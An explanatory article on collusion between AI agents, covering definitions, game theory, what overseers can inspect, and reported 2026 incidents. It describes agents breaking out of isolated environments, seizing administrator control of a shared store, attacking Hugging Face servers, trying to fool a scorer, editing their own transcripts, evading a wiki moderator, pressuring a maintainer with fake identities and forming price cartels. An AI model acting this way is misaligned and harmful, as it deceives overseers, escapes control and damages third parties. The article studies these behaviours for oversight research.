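# Collusion between AI systems: can inspecting their code and reasoning reveal or prevent it?

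## What is collusion between AI systems, and what can be inspected?

Collusion between AI systems is coordination among two or more agents that serves their own aims or scores and works against the purpose their overseer set. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and two running copies of one model count as two agents. The overseer is the person, organisation or monitoring system responsible for what the agents do. The term "collusion" comes from economics and law, where the textbook case is firms agreeing to keep prices high at their customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI, describing collusion as the problem of unwanted cooperation.

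For example, in code review, a programmer who wants to change a piece of software submits the change as a "pull request", and somebody else reads it before it goes in. AI agents now do both jobs, which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call closed-loop AI review in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). This is common on GitHub, a large site for sharing code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of those with a recorded review, 58.77% had only agents as reviewers and 10.14% had only humans. Some maintainers read a change without leaving a comment, so the record may understate human review. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly all of its own pull requests, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

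Suppose the overseer scores the coding agent by how many of its changes are accepted, and the reviewing agent by how quickly it clears its queue. The coding agent cannot make a change pass its tests, so it weakens the tests. The reviewing agent notices but approves the change anyway, and the coding agent never contests a careless review. Both scores go up while the software gets worse. The collusion is explicit if the agents agreed to this in messages, and tacit if they exchanged no messages and each adjusted to the other's record of leniency.

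This definition leaves out secrecy and intent, which many others include. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) describe the common definition as a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at somebody else's expense. Their own definition requires only that the members of a group communicated and then took actions that an outside party, such as the operator, considers harmful. They doubt that language models have preferences coherent enough to meet the other conditions. They also hold that agents that never communicate are merely coordinating, but they count watching another agent's past actions as communication, which narrows their disagreement with definitions that include tacit collusion.

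### What collusion is not

Most coordination between a coding agent and its reviewer is exactly what the overseer wants. The reviewer points out a fault, the coder fixes it, and they settle on a design. A collusive exchange may look much the same, and what separates the two is the purpose of the system. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, turn that into a measurement. They write the intended objective as a function F, and call a group of two or more agents collusive to degree Δ if its choices leave F at least Δ lower than normal operation would:

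F(normal outcome) − F(outcome with the group's choices) ≥ Δ

This works where somebody can write F down, as in their simulated tasks of sharing out software tickets or hospital transfers. Writing F down for "good software" is much harder. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list distinguishing useful cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem, and warn that penalizing all coordination would deter agents from cooperating when they should.

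A fall in F does not show that anybody coordinated, either. The coder may have misread the specification and the reviewer may have misread it in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version of this, in which two models judge the same claims separately. They call it false agreement when both accept a false one. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

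FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers can miss the same faults more often than they would if their errors were independent, even without colluding. If one misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%, independent errors would make both miss the same fault 0.5% of the time. If the first checker also misses every fault the better one misses, the rate is 5%, ten times as high. At a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, the rate is 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

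An overseer therefore has to judge any suspicion of collusion against the rate of shared error, which is not low. Across 15 models answering in text, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A cleaner test would remove the communication between the agents and check whether the bad approvals stop. Rose and colleagues include this condition in the strict form of their definition but drop it for practical use, because an overseer often cannot rerun events without the messages.

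Deception by a single agent is a different problem from collusion. If the coder hides a flaw and the reviewer honestly misses it, the reviewer is a victim. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of deception in a small experiment with Llama 2 7B, an early and weak model by current standards. They trained it further on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn high scores. It tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, and never when told that humans would. This was an attack on an overseer by a single agent, since the scoring model had not agreed to anything and gained nothing. A better scorer would have solved the problem, but a more capable reviewer may not help against collusion, since the colluding reviewer in the example had already found the fault.

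### Why AI oversight assumes that agents do not collude

Overseers set AI systems to check one another, commonly in code review, because people cannot read everything these systems produce. Researchers have proposed more ambitious checks, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and adversarial training, in which one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave. Hammond and colleagues point out that these schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion undermines them. If a debater declines to expose its opponent's false claim, the judge is worse off than with no debate, because the judge takes the silence as evidence that the claim is sound.

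Researchers disagree about how safe the assumption is. Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can make collusion fail even among systems far more capable than people. They would use many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, restrict the channels between them, and avoid repeated interactions, so that any one defector could expose the rest. He adds that good engineering favours most of these choices anyway. The standard reply is that very capable systems will find ways to cooperate if they all stand to gain from it, including ways the designers did not foresee. Neither side has proved its position, and Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of whether the proposed safety schemes withstand collusion.

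### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory has a standard model for the hopeful case, in which each agent has something to gain by exposing the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to "cooperate" with the other player or to "defect". Let the coding agent hold evidence that the reviewer skips its checks, and the reviewer hold evidence that the coder weakened the tests. To cooperate is to stay silent, and to defect is to report the other to the overseer. The payoffs here are those of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with the coder's payoff first in each cell:

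| | Reviewer stays silent | Reviewer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coder stays silent | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Coder reports | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the reviewer stays silent, the coder gets 2 for silence and 3 for reporting. If the reviewer reports, the coder gets −1 for silence and 0 for reporting. Reporting earns one point more in both cases, so the coder does not need to guess what the reviewer will do. Game theorists say that defection (here, reporting) strictly dominates cooperation (silence). The same reasoning holds for the reviewer, so both report and get 0, although mutual silence would have given each of them 2. Mutual reporting is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

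This result is the good one for the overseer, though textbooks usually present it as a sad one. When both agents report, the overseer learns about both faults and the agents share a total of 0. When one reports, the overseer learns about one fault and the total is 2. When neither does, the overseer learns nothing and the total is 4. Mutual "cooperation" in the game is therefore collusion from the overseer's point of view, and Duclaux and colleagues use "collusion" in this sense for cases where each agent is tempted to report.

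Competition authorities deliberately create the same dilemma through leniency programmes, under which the first cartel member to confess can escape its fine. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel.

The protection depends on the payoffs, however. If the payoff for reporting alone were 1 instead of 3, neither agent would gain by breaking a shared silence, so mutual silence would be an equilibrium too. Agents that already want the same outcome may have no reason to report. The argument also assumes that neither agent can make its choice depend on the other's. That assumption fails for programs that can read each other. Two such programs can both stay silent in a program equilibrium, a set of programs where no player would gain by submitting a different one.

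### What can be inspected

An overseer who suspects collusion has several layers to look at, and different people hold the keys to them.

- The scaffold is the ordinary, human-readable program around a model, including its prompts, tools, permissions, memory and logging, and the organisation that built the agent can normally read all of it.
- The weights are the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, and usually only the developer has them, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download.
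- The activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a particular text, and whoever runs the model on their own machines can record them, while a customer who rents it over the internet normally cannot.
- The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, which the developer can read and customers often see only in summary.
- The messages are what agents send one another, and whoever runs the channel can log them, provided the agents keep to that channel (in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, they built others).
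- The actions are what agents do, such as editing a file or approving a change, and the operator of the affected system usually has a record of them.

A transcript combines several of these. It records one agent's run, including its inputs, actions, outputs and, if saved, its chain of thought.

No single layer is enough to identify collusion. Actions can be ambiguous, since a reviewer's approval of a faulty change looks the same whether the reviewer colluded or made a mistake. Messages can also be misleading, because agents may plan collusion that they don't carry out. Nakamura and colleagues observed this "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in text to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive. Different organisations may also have access to different layers. A company that rents its coding agent's model from one developer and its reviewer's model from another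 can read both scaffolds, every logged message and every action, but neither model's activations. Each developer could record the activations of its own model, but not those of the other.

"Source code" means different things for a hand-written program and a neural network. In a hand-written reviewer, the code is the decision rule. It might approve a change if all tests pass and the payment files are untouched. Somebody who reads it and finds one more condition, "or if the author is agent 7", has found the collusion. A neural network's source code mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights, and it can be identical for a reviewer that colludes and one that doesn't, because the difference is in the weights. The models that Gorbett and colleagues tested have between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights, with no labels to show which ones encode such a condition. Idowu and colleagues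 consider it extraordinarily difficult to establish which weights, or which episodes of training, produced a collusive outcome.

Game theorists often set this difference aside. Duclaux and colleagues count software, model weights and even company bylaws as "programs", since their theory needs only a commitment that the other player can inspect. An auditor can't ignore the difference, because an AI agent is usually a readable scaffold around unreadable weights. A careful reader will find the favour to agent 7 if it is written in the reviewer's prompt, but reading the scaffold won't reveal the same tendency if training put it into the weights.

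### Transparency to whom?

Transparency to the overseer means that the people responsible for the agents can see some of these layers, while transparency between agents means that the agents can see them in one another. One disclosure may provide both kinds of transparency, and the two can have opposite effects on collusion.

Regulators of ordinary markets know that open records help expose corruption, but that published prices also let cartel members check that nobody is cheating. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which container shipping companies had been publicly announcing future price rises. The European Commission made them stop publishing such intentions when they were not binding, which left both customers and competing shipping companies with somewhat less information.

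The same could happen in the code repository. If the overseer stores the reviewer's full instructions there, the overseer's colleagues can check them for mistakes, but the coding agent can read them too and may learn which files the reviewer skips or when it reports another agent. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat what each agent can observe about the other as something a designer controls. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tools to decide what to reveal to which agents. An overseer can keep some layers private, for example by recording activations without showing them to any other agent. However, two agents may know that they run on the same base model, and can infer a good deal about each other from that even if nobody has disclosed any code.

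## Have AI systems colluded without being told to?

AI systems have colluded without being told to, at least in tests. In the summer of 2026, three separate groups of investigators described AI agents that coordinated against their operators' wishes without any person asking them to. The largest case involved about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and ended in a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It also has the best evidence, because investigators could read the agents' messages alongside the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

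### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both cover the incident. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff wrote the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran each agent in its own closed environment, which was meant to keep the agents apart. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

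The closed environments shared an internal store called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. On 12 May, in an earlier training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. A day later, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious traffic to that run and saw the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased every message, and restarted its tests with tens of thousands of agents on 7 July.

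The message board reappeared on 8 July. OpenAI had closed some of the routes the agents had used to leave text in the store, so they found another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a board more obvious to it. If so, wiping the store deleted the messages but did not undo the effect of that training on the model.

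The main board started late that evening, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had concluded from a paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did over the next four days was an attempt to get past this check. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so any of these agents could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

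The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that attempt, because agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private files, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

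Most of the agents dropped out of the attack before anyone shut it down. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the breach until 20 July, after a separate alert that agents in the store had been attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model. They had found material the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator control.

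### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The new agent identified three options: replace the target program with an easier copy, falsify the record of what an agent had done, or interfere with the scoring. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. METR estimates that the new agent wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. It played only a small part in the Hugging Face attack, where other coordinators took over and assigned agents to different "lanes".

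The agents also invented rules for working together. They assigned owners to shared resources and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. Some set up personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, so that readers could check who wrote them. The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. METR could not determine how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

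Some experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. For example, agents tried to find out what the scorer did after a submission, but each agent stopped running once it had submitted, so several left behind small programs that would report to the board afterward. A faulty program could ruin the agent's own score, and the agent could never use what the program reported. The agent that first suggested this removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high. Others went through with riskier tests. One tried to force its environment to restart and announced that it would report back, but it never posted again.

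The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left, and the recruiters could be insistent. They often told an agent that it had nothing to lose because it had already seen the calculated flag and the scorer would disqualify it anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated and then agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The volunteers did give up their runs, but many believed they were giving up very little.

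METR describes one agent that came across another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and declined to take any part in the attack. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A few agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

### How good is the evidence?

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it. They estimate their transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July. Agents also used other channels, restarts erased parts of some transcripts, and some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information,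 though METR says it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. For the May boards and for events after 13 July, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account.

The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model writing the summaries was deliberately deceptive, but could not rule it out. It also says that reading so many transcripts of colluding agents might have made collusion more salient to the model.

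### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. After the Hugging Face attack, they had searched the public internet for traces of AI agents and found about 18,000 posts on a handful of wikis (websites that visitors can edit). Most of the attention went to DseWiki, a largely abandoned German-language wiki about programming.

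According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the agents had to search the web to answer questions about US statistics, with only seconds for each question. OpenAI meant them to be able to read web pages but not write to them, and the agents found a way around this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' finding that the agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways to bypass their restrictions.

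Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed the clutter on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ and posted a notice telling others where to look. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

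The researchers had only the agents' public posts to work from. They could count names, but a name may not correspond to a single agent. TechSpot reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 names in the published dataset, and noze reports more than 3,700 names in the larger set of posts. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". Without transcripts, nobody outside the company can check the agents' instructions or reasoning. Nobody has explained how so many agents ended up at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

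The full extent is also unclear. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites after the first publication. Researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

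### The AI Security Institute's tests

The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then searched the transcripts with automated tools and had experts read them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, accounted for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

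Only a small part of the incident was coordination between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. AISI's summary does not name the models involved in this coordination, although Mythos 5 was behind most of the incident.

In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the human maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. This was deception by a single agent rather than collusion, though the fake identities may have looked like a group of colluding reviewers.

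AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood they were acting on real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. In others, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI plans an independent review with METR.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

The investigators describe the behavior differently. METR and AISI mostly write about collaboration, and OpenAI about unauthorized communication. Byrd, one of the wiki researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents were persistent and clever in finding ways "to collude with each other".

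The Hugging Face incident fits the broad definition of collusion. OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do by itself, but the agents pooled their work to get credit for tasks they had not solved. The collusion was also explicit, since they made their plans in messages. The incident fits less well with the stricter definition that Rose and colleagues describe, which also requires secrecy and a benefit to the colluders. The agents put great effort into misleading an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. The agents that gave up their own runs gained nothing themselves, so the incident meets the benefit requirement only if a benefit to the group counts.

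The wiki case probably qualifies too, if the task was meant to test each agent separately. The AISI case is the weakest of the three. The agent accepted help when it picked up an account somebody had left for it, but the published evidence does not show that the two sides agreed on anything.

"Without being told to" also needs qualification. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. Agents that reached the board also received requests from other agents, which METR says they may have taken as instructions. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. But that figure covers only break-ins, so it is weak evidence of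 whether the agents would still coordinate.

A bigger limitation is that none of these agents had the job of checking another. No agent could raise its score by reporting the others, so they never faced the temptation to betray each other that drives the Prisoner's Dilemma. The incidents show that agents will coordinate when they have no incentive to betray each other, but not whether the same agents would stay silent if reporting raised their scores.

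A Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes comes a little closer. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematics problems, a public board and private messages, and told them not to cheat. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. The trick spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Only 14 agents cheated, five of them after some hesitation. Another 24 refused and objected, in some cases by warning the others or filing reports, and 62 never noticed. The cheats were taking credit that honest agents could have earned, so the honest agents, unlike the agents on OpenAI's board, had a reason to complain. They also had a channel for complaints, although nobody was monitoring it during the run.

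## Why would separate AI systems help one another?

The simplest explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents shared a goal, and one agent's success did not harm the others. They all believed they faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one agent would work for all of them. METR had an AI system tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were tagged as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. The tags overlap, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

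A shared goal explains what the agents worked on, but something else must explain why most of them helped others without asking for anything in return. A self-interested agent would leave the risky work to others and collect the results, and METR noticed no free-riding of this kind. A few agents bargained, including one that offered to help keep another's file in place if the other did the same for it. Most simply gave away exploits and tools, and some passed on their notes as their own budgets ran out.

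### Training to work in teams

OpenAI traces the improvised channels to training with its official collaboration tool, in which a lead agent starts and directs others, called subagents. The company also found earlier signs of the behaviour during training, when some agents wrote notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and sometimes began to collaborate. Training then reinforced this. In one of the training runs for the main model involved in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

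This is good evidence that the habit existed before the incident, but it doesn't show what caused it. Other kinds of cheating also increased over these training runs, and an agent that has learned to look for shortcuts would find other agents' notes useful even if it had never worked in a team. Comparing the model with a similar one trained without the collaboration tool would be a better test.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that training as a subagent may teach a model to defer, so that it drops its own task when the group assigns it another. The 25 agents that joined the attack when assigned to it fit this explanation. Anderson would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned to recruit help as a general strategy.

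### Copies of one model

Nearly all the agents in the incident ran on one model. Two copies of a model with similar information will tend to make the same choice, and an agent that knows this may treat it as a reason to cooperate. Suppose the coding agent and the reviewer in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma are copies, and the coder thinks there is a chance r that the reviewer will choose whatever the coder chooses. The expected payoffs for the coder are then:

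Silence: 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1

Reporting: 3(1 − r) = 3 − 3r

Under evidential decision theory, the coder treats its own choice as evidence about the reviewer's, so silence is better when r is above two-thirds. Under causal decision theory, the coder should report, because its choice does not cause the reviewer's and reporting earns one point more whatever the reviewer does. Similarity therefore gives an agent a reason to collude only if the agent follows evidential decision theory.

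There is little sign that the agents on OpenAI's board helped one another because they reasoned that they were alike. METR's list of motives has no category for this. The transcripts do show copies behaving alike without reasoning about their similarity, which made the board easier to build and use. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. Agents also understood cryptic messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

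Copies of the same model can also go wrong together. Anderson argues that when one instance misbehaves in some situation, others in that situation are likely to misbehave too, and recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family, to monitor agents.

### "Peers doing it"

One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope but carried on, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." After another agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. Imitation could explain this rise, but so could hundreds of agents each noticing that the attack had become more promising.

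Anderson also argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may only have given them an excuse. The Google DeepMind mathematics experiment is also evidence against simple imitation, because most of the agents that noticed the cheating trick refused to use it. Refusing was probably easier because they had been told not to cheat and had many problems they could solve honestly.

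### Cartels and competitive training

Some training prepares agents to compete, and the best-known evidence of its effects comes from simulated vending machines. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Claude World, the model recruited all three of its competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

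Anthropic trained its next model, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on defending itself against hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company later found this training had contributed to misbehaviour and left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, so Anderson's claim that the lying and the cartels disappeared is too strong for the cartels. Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running the business. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's safety documentation, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that it did somewhat worse than its predecessor in adversarial situations, which Mowshowitz thinks probably came from leaving out the same training.

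Removing the training is the closest thing to an experiment on the causes of collusion, but the two models may differ in other ways. Opus 4.6 had already formed a cartel, so either it had received similar training or a model can form cartels without it. Cartels also reappeared with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

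Other models also collude on prices. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions in which agents could message one another. Every model in the study formed cartels, although no prompt suggested it. Competitive training may make cartels more common, but a profitable agreement and a way to negotiate it seem to be enough to produce them.

The cartels also show that agents don't need to be copies of one another to collude. TechFeed describes a July 2026 Arena round in which Claude Opus 5 colluded with rivals while competing against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were.

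It is less clear that these cartels work against the overseer, who scored the agents only on how much money they made.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Cartel members expect to profit, so the cartels help little in explaining why agents risked their own runs for information they would never use. Concern for their own scores doesn't explain it either. Many of the agents believed their scores were already lost, so they thought they were risking little, but they still needed some reason to take the risk.

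Agent KAM1196A had promised to try taking down its own target program, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay the test by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A considered fairness and the value to the group, and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR could not confirm that it ran the test.

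In a case like this, an agent needs only a little concern for others to volunteer. Suppose it puts its own chance of passing at 1% and thinks the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up its 1% chance, and the others together gain 300 times as much. It would volunteer even if it cared about each of them only a hundredth as much as about itself.

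Deference and a mild concern for peers therefore fit these cases best. Similarity could also justify a sacrifice if an agent followed the rule it would have chosen for every copy before knowing which one would have to make the sacrifice. KAM1196A's reasoning was about a promise, obedience and the total benefit to the group, and these reasons would apply even if the other agents were not copies.

### Would advanced AIs side with one another?

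The 2026 incidents are relevant to an older dispute about AIs far more capable than today's. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people cannot keep playing AIs off against each other once the AIs can reason about one another's code. In one of his examples, one AI designs a machine and another checks the design, and each has a different secret goal. The designer commits to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving the design. People can't verify such commitments, so they are left out of the bargain.

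In *Strategic Implications of AIs' Ability to Coordinate at Low Cost* (2019), Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, expected AIs to coordinate more easily and with more trust than people can. At the extreme, they might merge into a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

Both arguments assume that AIs will be able to trust one another's commitments in a way that people cannot. Yudkowsky's also assumes that the AIs would gain more from a deal among themselves than from reporting one another to people.

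Eric Drexler first argued for diverse systems and restricted communication channels in reply to such arguments, in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). Systems that collude against people usually have to deceive them, and the deception lasts only while every system that could expose it stays quiet. His argument assumes that developers can create real diversity and control the channels, and that at least one capable system will expose the deception.

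The 2026 evidence doesn't test Yudkowsky's central premise, because no agent is known to have verified another's code or weights. The signatures on OpenAI's message board could show who wrote a message, but not whether the writer would keep a promise. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without verifying each other's code or weights, so collusion could happen well before the AIs Yudkowsky had in mind exist.

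The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of copies of one model pursuing the same aim over several days. That is nearly the opposite of the arrangement Drexler recommends, so it doesn't show that his arrangement would fail. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and failed, which casts doubt on his premise that developers can control the channels between them.

Having many agents did not lead any of them to report the others either. Of the few that considered alerting people, some thought it was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. An overseer who relies on one agent to expose the rest has to give it a reason to report and someone to report to.

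The vending cartels suggest that using models from different developers is not enough to prevent collusion when every model profits from an agreement. But they are a weak test of Drexler's full proposal, because the Arena lets agents negotiate freely for a simulated year. The mathematics experiment is more encouraging for Drexler, since some agents objected even though all 100 were copies of one another.

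### When correctable agents become uncorrectable together

People can also lose control of a group of AIs that are not cooperating. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Each agent in the paper's model can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a harmful action.

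Their opening example has two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. The first system's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it waits. The same holds for the second system, so each is corrigible by itself. When both are running, they do best if both wait, and neither gains by switching to acting. But if the first expects the second to act, it gets 2 for waiting and 3 for acting, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore a second equilibrium, in which neither system consults a person and each gets 3 instead of 6. A system that is sure the other is running does better by acting if it thinks the other is more than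 two-thirds likely to act.

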